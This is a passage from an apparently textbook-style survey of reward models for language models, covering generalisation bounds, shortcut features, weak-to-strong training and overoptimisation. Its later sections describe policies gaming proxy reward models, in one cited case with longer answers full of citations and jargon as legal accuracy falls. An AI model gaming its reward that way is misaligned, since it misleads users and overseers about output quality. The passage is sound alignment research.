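The difference of more than ten points on general chat is large, given that the two reward models used the same data and loss. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the implicit model's dependence on particular words, which lowers its accuracy because test responses often express familiar qualities in new wording. Both methods score close to the maximum on the mathematics dataset, which leaves little room for a difference. But when Razin and colleagues tested the models trained on general chat on mathematics and code, the implicit ones were more accurate.

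One earlier explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models was that they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The models had to tell whether a route through a network of points visits each point once and returns to the start. On new examples, the implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit model 98.0%, although the implicit model could not produce a single correct route. A model can therefore learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them.

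The comparison between full fine-tuning and frozen features is less certain. With 1,000 comparisons, full fine-tuning did better by 0.06 on HH-RLHF and worse by 0.09 on summaries. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs that Tao and colleagues report for their own method. With eight times as much data, full fine-tuning was ahead on both tasks. For the extra comparisons, the language model generated the responses and another reward model ranked them, so human comparisons might give a different result. The pattern is consistent with frozen features limiting overfitting on small samples but also limiting what the reward model can learn from larger ones.

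## Accuracy on comparisons unlike the training data

Held-out tests and VC bounds rely on new comparisons coming from the same distribution as the training comparisons, but in practice they often come from a different one. A developer may train a reward model on questions about safety and then use it on coding questions, or train it on one group's judgements and use it for another group. Training on more comparisons of the original kind reduces the error on that kind, but may do little to reduce the error on the new ones.

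Suppose only the pairs change, and no kind of pair is more than C times as common in the new distribution as in the training distribution. The pairs that the function ranks wrongly are then at most C times as common as before, so the new true error is at most C times the old one. In the earlier estate agent example, the pairs that the flat hunter's function ranked wrongly were 40 times as common in the agent's selection as on the whole market, so its error rose by the full factor of C. If the new pairs include a kind that never occurred in training, C is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the new error.

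The labels can also change while the pairs stay the same. Suppose a function agrees with its training annotators on 95% of pairs, and a new group disagrees with those annotators on 20% of pairs. The function's accuracy for the new group is then between 75% and 85%, depending on how many of its errors fall on pairs where the two groups disagree. A function that matched the training annotators on every pair would be 80% accurate for the new group.

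### Margin and connectivity

For language models, C is usually infinite because almost every prompt and response is new. A reward model can still judge new responses well if they share features with the training responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive a bound that takes these shared features into account. They assume that a true score function r* generates the training labels through the Bradley–Terry model and that accuracy on the test pairs is measured against the same r*, so only the choice of pairs differs between training and testing.

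The bound depends on a function r's margin between two responses, y and y′, to a prompt x:

Δ_r = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Let a be the true margin on some pair and b the learned one. The learned function orders the pair correctly if

|b − a| < |a|.

If a is positive, this inequality implies b > a − a = 0, and if a is negative, it implies b < a + |a| = 0. Either way, b has the same sign as a. An error of 1.9 therefore cannot change the sign when the true margin is 2, but an error just over 0.1 can when the true margin is 0.1. Pukdee and colleagues also allow the two sides to be equal. In that case b can be zero, which is a tie, but their accuracy bound does not depend on it.

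Training limits the margin errors on the training pairs, and connectivity determines how much those errors can grow on the test pairs. In its general form, connectivity is

λ = the minimum, over functions f and g in the class, of (average of (Δ_f − Δ_g)² on training pairs) / (average of (Δ_f − Δ_g)² on test pairs).

If λ is close to zero, the class contains two functions that make nearly the same predictions on the training pairs but very different predictions on the test pairs. The training data cannot show which is right. If the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, λ is 1.

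Suppose the flat hunter has compared only flats on one street. These flats typically differ by 2 points for size but by 0.2 for closeness to work, while flats across the city typically differ by 2 points for both. An error of 0.5 in the weight on closeness changes the margin by 0.1 on a typical training pair and by 1 on a typical pair from across the city. If differences in size and closeness are unrelated, λ is (0.1/1)² = 0.01. In general, the connectivity of a linear class depends on the combination of features that varies least in the training pairs relative to the test pairs.

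If the function stores a separate score for each item, connectivity depends on which items are compared in the training data. For example, with ten flats, the test pairs might be drawn uniformly from all 45 possible pairs.

| Pairs in the training data | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All 45 pairs, equally often | 1 |
| One flat against each of the other nine | 0.5 |
| A chain: 1–2, 2–3, …, 9–10 | 0.05 |
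| Two groups with no comparison between them | 0 |

If ten flats are compared in a chain, each with the next, the estimated difference between the first and last is the sum of nine estimated differences, so errors accumulate. If the flats form two groups with no comparisons between them, the data contain no information about how a flat in one group compares with a flat in the other.

The accuracy bound combines margin and connectivity. Choose any threshold k above zero. The function orders a pair correctly whenever the true margin is at least k and the margin error is less than k, so

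accuracy ≥ P(true margin is at least k in size) − P(margin error is at least k).

If M is the mean squared margin error on the test pairs, Markov's inequality limits the last probability to M/k². Pukdee and colleagues then show that M is at most a constant times K/λ, which gives

accuracy ≥ P(|Δ_r*| ≥ k) − D × K / (k²λ),

where D is a constant. The term K contains the Rademacher complexity of the class on the training pairs, plus an allowance for the required confidence that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound holds for every k, so the analyst can use whichever k gives the highest value.

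Suppose that 90% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 0.5, 60% have a true margin of at least 1, and M is at most 0.025. With a threshold of k = 0.5, the accuracy is at least 90% − 10% = 80%. If connectivity is five times lower, the limit on M rises to 0.125. The better of the two thresholds is then k = 1, but it guarantees an accuracy of only 60% − 12.5% = 47.5%, which is lower than the 50% expected from guessing.

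The bound's numerical value is rarely useful. The bound divides K by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible margins, because a given change in the margin barely affects the loss where the curve is flat. If scores lie between −1 and 1, that slope is 0.105. If they lie between −5 and 5, it is about 0.000045, which makes the last term in the bound more than 2,000 times larger.

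### Experiments with known scores

Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data with 16 items, each described by 128 random numbers. The items served as both prompts and responses. They used a small neural network to define the true scores and trained another network of the same design.

One experiment tested the effect of margins by replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ones that kept the items in the same order. Accuracy rose substantially when there were few comparisons, and the gain shrank as the sample grew. The gain was largest on the pairs whose original margins were smallest. Some of it probably came from less noisy labels, because under the Bradley–Terry model a wider margin also makes the better option win more often.

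To vary connectivity, they changed how the rejected responses were chosen, from mostly low-scoring ones to mostly high-scoring ones. Connectivity peaked at an estimated value of about 4 between these extremes and fell to 0.03 and 0.006 at the extremes themselves. These figures use a slightly different scale, on which identical distributions do not give exactly 1. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but was not always good when connectivity was high.

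Pukdee and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to connectivity describing the worst case in the class. That would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, but not poor accuracy despite high connectivity. Small margins are a more natural explanation for the latter, and a further experiment supports it. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the true scores were far apart, but made no difference when they were close together.

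### Four datasets and one test

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Each reward model was a linear head on the frozen representations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Among the training datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, and SHP contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

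| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy requires both large margins and high connectivity. In their explanation, SHP beats the two safety datasets despite its small margins because it has the highest connectivity, and UltraFeedback does best because it also has large margins. The accuracy figures clearly show that the choice of training data matters, but the evidence that margins and connectivity are the reason is weak. With two explanatory quantities and only four datasets, it is easy to find some explanation of this kind that fits. PKU-SafeRLHF also has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF, yet training on it gives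 accuracy that is no lower.

The measured quantities do not match the theory closely either. The theorem defines the margin using the true scores on the test pairs, so it would be the same in every row of the table. The table instead gives the learned models' margins, and the scale of those margins depends partly on training. Connectivity should be about 1 when UltraFeedback supplies both the training and the test pairs, but the estimate is 0.0009. This is probably because the representation has 4,096 entries, so with 10,000 comparisons some combination of features varies very little in the training sample by chance.

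The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, instead of people, so accuracy here means agreement with Skywork. A dataset could achieve high accuracy because its annotators favour the kinds of responses that Skywork scores highly. Connectivity would not reveal this, because its formula does not use the labels.

### When no scores fit the preferences

The accuracy bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. A function that predicted the outcome of each pair directly could reach 80% accuracy, while the best ranking reaches 60%.

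Preferences can be inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model even without a cycle. The model assumes that odds multiply, so if A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 4 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If A beats C only 85% of the time, no scores fit exactly. The fitted scores may still rank the three options correctly, but some of the predicted probabilities will be wrong.

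Pukdee and colleagues show that when real preferences don't follow a Bradley–Terry model, training with enough data finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them. This is because the expected loss equals, apart from a constant, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted probabilities, a measure of how far apart they are, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. More comparisons make the estimate of that closest model more accurate, but the difference between the model and the real preferences remains.

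Because of this weighting, the closest model also depends on which pairs the data contain. If the training data omit the comparison between A and C in the cycle above, scores can fit the other two pairs perfectly, but they then predict that A beats C 94% of the time, when A actually wins 20% of the time. A held-out test on the same two pairs would show no error in the predicted probabilities.

In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues added cycles to a set of preferences without changing its closest Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities, in percentage points.

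| Training comparisons | Bradley–Terry preferences | The same with cycles added |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

In both cases the learned scores approached the same target. With cycles, the scores' typical error fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the error in the probabilities remained large.

The way developers collect comparisons can indicate whether the model is suitable. If the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources, the Bradley–Terry model always holds. A response's score is then

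r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities of appearing as the chosen and the rejected response. A response that is three times as likely to appear as chosen has a score of log 3, or about 1.1. Some developers instead make the chosen response by editing the rejected one, which violates independence. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, and it is no more than that, because dependent responses can still have preferences that scores reproduce.

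### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the training labels but is not what people care about. Using it raises accuracy on an ordinary held-out test, because the same correlation is present there. On other data, accuracy falls if the correlation weakens and can drop below 50% if it reverses.

Preference labels can easily create a potential shortcut. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to run from a starting point to one of three launch pads in the video game *Bleeding Edge*. A program supplied the labels by ranking runs to a chosen pad first, runs to the other pads second and runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, it preferred shorter runs.

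Suppose the agent reaches each pad equally often and equally quickly, and fails in 11% of runs, the actual failure rate. A reward model that used only a run's duration would then order about 82% of pairs correctly. But it could not distinguish the chosen pad from the other two, so on pairs with one run to the chosen pad and one to another, it would be right half the time, or less if the chosen pad were the farthest away.

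The reward models that Jelley and colleagues built on the agent's own representations exceeded 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons, so these models had probably learned more than duration. Models built on random projections of the images were less accurate at every sample size. But the test runs came from the same agent as the training runs, so the models built on the agent's representations may still have relied partly on duration.

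Response length is an obvious possible shortcut in language data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred response is the longer one in six datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (part of HH-RLHF) | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless (part of HH-RLHF) | 43% |
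| PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% |
| RAIL | 34% |

Always choosing the longer response would beat guessing on the three helpfulness datasets but do worse than guessing on the three harmlessness datasets. This may be because a short refusal is often the safest answer to a harmful request.

These figures show how much accuracy a reward model could lose if it used length, though not whether reward models do use it. Suppose a reward model is 85% accurate when the preferred response is longer and 61% accurate when it is shorter. Its overall accuracy is 75% on data with Anthropic Helpful's mix of these two kinds of pair and 69% on data with RAIL's mix, even if nothing else changes. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind would reveal the problem.

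Oprea and Bâra looked for such biases in their HH-RLHF reward models. They report that length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each had weak effects alone, but that combinations of these features influenced the models' preferences. Adding the four features increased AUC in tests on HH-RLHF itself, but an explicit length feature might lower accuracy on a dataset where length has the opposite relation to preference.

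### Accuracy across datasets

Le and colleagues trained reward models on each of the six datasets separately and tested them on the other datasets of the same type. The two tables below show the pairwise accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the datasets' original labels.

| Trained on | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
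| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Accuracies are best compared within each column, because some test sets are much easier than others. On the helpfulness datasets, training on a different dataset lowers accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Results on the harmlessness datasets are less regular. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test comparisons, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF is the least accurate of the three, seven points behind the model trained on RAIL. Qwen models of similar size show the same pattern. Training data from the test distribution are therefore not always the best available, perhaps because another dataset has cleaner labels or covers the relevant distinctions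 better.

Several things change at once in these experiments, so the results cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from new prompts, new styles of response or new standards of judgement. For example, HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and Anthropic Helpful's average 162. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, while several human annotators graded each pair in HelpSteer3.

### Weak labels and representation anchoring

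Le and colleagues mainly study weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels that a smaller model supplies. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of each dataset with its original labels, then used it to label the other half with probabilities. They then trained a larger reward model on those probabilities. The small and large models had 1 and 8 billion parameters in the Llama experiments, and 1.7 and 8 billion in the Qwen experiments.

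Their remedy for poor transfer is representation anchoring, which penalises changes to the representations that the large model had before this training. The loss becomes

preference loss + λ × (drift on the first response + drift on the second response).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not connectivity. The drift is the squared difference between the final-layer representations of the trained model and a frozen copy, averaged over all the tokens in a response. Anchoring is a compromise between freezing the features and fine-tuning them freely. It adds about 14% to training time in a typical run but doesn't slow the model afterwards, because the developer can discard the frozen copy once training ends.

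Le and colleagues compared anchoring with three alternatives. Plain training uses the weak labels as they are. The confidence method adds a term that rewards confident predictions by the large model, so that it copies fewer of the small model's mistakes. In SEAM, the large model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the small model then chooses the label. The next table gives the results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

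| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, original labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, plain training on weak labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large model, confidence method | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Large model, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Large model, anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

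After plain training, the large model beats the small one on HelpSteer3 but is only slightly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Anchoring raises its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by almost seven points without lowering it on HelpSteer3. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Le and colleagues chose the penalty's strength in this experiment. They kept that strength for the Qwen experiments that tested other values.

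Simpler restraints gave part of the gain. Stopping training early raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 56.8%, and penalising changes in the model's weights raised it to 57.1%. The weight penalty also reached 72.9% on UltraFeedback, higher than anchoring did. Le and colleagues tried three strengths of anchoring, and the weakest worked best, which suggests that a reward model's features need to be able to change somewhat during training.

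Anchoring has a modest benefit across both model families and all six datasets. Le and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a training dataset and a different test dataset, measuring how far each weakly trained model fell short of a large model trained on the test dataset's original labels. The average shortfall was 6.4 points with plain training and 5.5 with anchoring. Anchoring was the best of the four methods in 11 of the 24.

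Most of the shortfall comes from training on a different dataset rather than from weak labels. Large models trained on the original labels of a different dataset already fall short by 5.2 points on average. In Le and colleagues' full results, this loss is about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Weak labels add another 1.2 points with plain training and 0.2 with anchoring. The experiment did not test whether anchoring would also reduce the larger loss, because the models trained on original labels did not use it.

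Anchoring can also fail. When Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored model scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that supplied its labels. The large model trained on the original labels reached only 58.4%. Preserving the original features cannot reconcile two datasets that reward different things.

### Different preferences for the same task

People may want different answers to the same question, so a reward model needs to score responses according to the request. The benchmark *RMGAP* tests this with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each response. In a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation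 for a teenagers' safety workshop. With two paraphrases of each prompt, the total is 13,164.

In this design, each response is the right answer to one of the four prompts and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward model that ranked responses only by length or formality would therefore score exactly 25% on best-of-4 accuracy and 50% on pairwise accuracy, no better than chance.

*RMGAP* tested 24 configurations of reward models and language models acting as judges. Consistency in the table is the share of cases where a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt.

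| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four responses | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four responses | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to score each response | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best result, 49.27%, is well above the 25% that a model with a fixed taste would score, but it still means choosing the wrong response about half the time. The top two models differ by only 0.11 points, which is negligible because the sampling error is at least ±0.9 points. Their consistency differs much more, but consistency has no value without accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would be 100% consistent.

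The results also support the earlier finding that DPO's implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit reward models. Of two Tulu 3 models with the same 8-billion-parameter base, the explicit reward model had a best-of-4 accuracy of 39.3% and the DPO model 31.1%.

These scores fall below the attainable maximum by an uncertain amount. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and two more language models checked them, with a third to settle disagreements. People inspected a random 20% of the tasks. Real users might not always agree that the intended response is best, especially in the reasoning tasks, where a correct derivation leaves less room for differences in style. Skywork's best-of-4 accuracy was 42.0% on those tasks and 56.1% on chat.

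*RMGAP* also covers only preferences that the prompt makes clear. Unstated preferences, such as a dislike of formal answers, are harder to predict because two users can send the same prompt and want different responses. A reward model that sees only the prompt and the response will rank the responses the same way for both users, so it will be wrong for one of them whenever they disagree.

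## Errors that appear when the learned function is used to choose

A learned function can do well on held-out comparisons from the right distribution and still lead to disappointing choices, because pairwise accuracy counts every comparison equally, while a choice depends only on the highest-scoring option. An option can score highest because it is good or because the function overrates it, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests.

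### The selection effect

Suppose the true values of the flats on the market follow a standard normal distribution, and the learned score is

score = true value + error,

where the error is also standard normal and independent of the true value. The difference between two flats' scores then has a correlation of 1/√2 with the difference between their true values. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the function's pairwise accuracy is 75%.

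Suppose the function picks the flat with the highest score out of 100. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, and the scores have variance 2, so the top score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to that variance, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The chosen flat therefore has an expected true value of 1.77, and the function overrates it by 1.77 on average, even though its errors average zero over the whole market. A perfect function would choose a flat worth 2.51 on average.

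Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal values and errors with mean zero:

E[true value | score = s] = s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

Under this rule a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so a longer search still helps. Halving every score in the flat example would remove the disappointment without changing which option is chosen.

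The outcome is different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one flat in 1,000 has an extra error of at least 10, which exceeds any higher level x with probability 10/x. The table compares the two cases.

| Flats searched | Average top score, normal errors | True value of choice, normal errors | True value of choice, heavy-tailed errors |
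|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.02 |

Among 1,000 flats, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the extra error. Such a flat almost always ranks first, though its true value is about average. With 10,000 flats, choosing by the function is hardly better than choosing at random. A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the extra errors lower pairwise accuracy only from 75% to 74.95%.

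Whether true values or errors have the heavier tail matters more than the size of the errors alone. If true values have the heavier tail, a very high score usually indicates a very good option, and searching further continues to help.

### Experiments on overoptimisation

Training a language model against a reward model also selects for responses that score highly. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising but the true quality of the responses falls.

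In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several models to summarise Reddit posts, each optimised to a different degree against an early version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

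A later reward model from the same project undervalued improvements that made summaries shorter, a weakness that training could exploit. When people edited summaries to improve them, the model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improved version was shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still make a systematic error, though these results do not show that length caused the earlier decline.

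Human judgements are too expensive for measuring the effect in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a language model, the policy, against each proxy. At each stage they could score the policy's responses with the gold model.

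They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy selects one. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes to produce responses with higher proxy scores. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses y from π.

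The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π₀ rarely produces. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The gold score rose at first and then fell with both methods. With d = √KL and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

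R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

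In the flat example with normal errors, the true value of the choice is between 0.92 and 0.95 times d in every row of the table, so it rises almost linearly with d. Independent normal errors therefore cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. Optimisation produces responses unlike the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores are less reliable for such responses. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the contribution of distribution shift separately.

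They also varied several parts of the experiment.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Higher gold scores; β falls smoothly with size |
| More comparisons | Higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons |
| Four epochs on the same comparisons instead of one | No change in gold score |
| Larger policy, 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion | Smaller gain, with the peak at almost the same KL |

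Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain. KL also counts policy changes unrelated to reward, so it is a poor measure for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold model's labels contained no noise, and the gold model may have shared errors with the proxies, since all were GPT-3-style models. The experiments also leave out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want. Real reward models could therefore fail sooner than the proxies did.

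Later work has confirmed that true quality can fall as a proxy score rises, and has shown that this can happen even at a small KL. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal reasoning raised its proxy reward from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL at step 45 was about 0.007. On a larger set of 320 questions, full training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The proxy was almost uncorrelated with accuracy throughout training, so the failure came from a proxy that was poor from the start rather than from over-optimising a good one.

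Gao and colleagues' formulas do not specify how far a proxy fitted to a given number of comparisons can be optimised before the gold reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this as choosing a KL budget K for a proxy fitted to M comparisons. In its account of the earlier results, the gold reward grows like √K at first and falls beyond some K*, which must depend on M.

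### Does higher accuracy give better outputs?

There is strong evidence that benchmark scores help predict how well a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from the same language model on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. The researchers used a fairly weak language model because stronger models' responses were too often all correct for the choice to matter. The correlation may therefore be lower for stronger models.

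The results for reinforcement learning are less encouraging. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with a starting model and prompts that match the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
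| Three weak ones, from training on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three with a different starting model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

The correlation between the benchmark score and the result of PPO is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 without the three weak ones. The benchmark thus identifies very bad reward models, but among the others the highest scorers gave some of the worst results. The three with a different starting model were also the best of the 17 at best-of-n selection, so they were not inaccurate in general.

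Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the published reward model directly. Their results come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they do not show how quickly each policy would have deteriorated with further training.

*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write a rationale before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the accuracy of the models' verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained with those models, while a score that also requires a sound rationale correlated at 0.95. A model that reaches the right verdicts for the wrong reasons may misjudge the new responses that a policy produces during training. However, the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a low correlation likely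 even if accuracy matters.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses by individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with results from both best-of-n sampling and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do. This is some evidence that accuracy is more informative when the test resembles the intended use.

### Why accuracy and usefulness diverge

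One reason is that the comparisons that decide a choice are harder than average. In the first flat example, the function orders 75% of random pairs correctly. But when it ranks 100 flats, it puts the better of its top two first only about 60% of the time. The two scores are usually close, so errors can easily reverse the order.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of score differences, which pairwise accuracy ignores. In a simple policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response to a prompt, and no KL penalty, training changes the logit of response y at a rate of

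π(y | x) × (r(x, y) − average score of the policy's responses).

If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every rate is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by reward variance, the variance of the scores of a policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

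(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the reward variance to an eighth doubles the minimum training time. Training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. A perfect ranking is always enough for best-of-n sampling, however, because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

They tested the theory with six reward models and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using another reward model as the source of true rewards. They put all the scores on a common scale because multiplying scores by a constant changes their variance. The table gives correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch of reinforcement learning.

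| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset | −0.51 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of reward variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not show that accuracy is harmful, because one of the six reward models was perfectly accurate but built by Razin and colleagues to have low variance, and with so few models it strongly affects the results. They also found that the benefit of variance is limited. In tests with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but its inaccuracy kept the true reward from rising as much. In the main experiment, training on some proxies improved the policy faster during the first epochs than training on the true reward, but with longer training the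 benefits of these proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

A benchmark can also be misleading when its test responses differ from the policy's own. Razin and colleagues trained five of their reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the initial policy, and three of the mixtures show this effect.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
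|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the first reward model, which is the least accurate on the responses it would judge during training. The mismatch can grow as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their initial models. For summaries from models trained with human feedback, the rate fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

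### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Combining several reward models that make different mistakes can stop the policy from exploiting a mistake that only one of them makes. When five functions score the flats in the first example with independent normal errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the expected true value of the highest-scoring flat out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.29. If half of each function's error variance is shared with the others, averaging five raises the expected true value only to 1.98, and adding more functions could not raise it above 2.05.

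Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine reward models. Mean optimisation uses the average score. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score from any member. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores.

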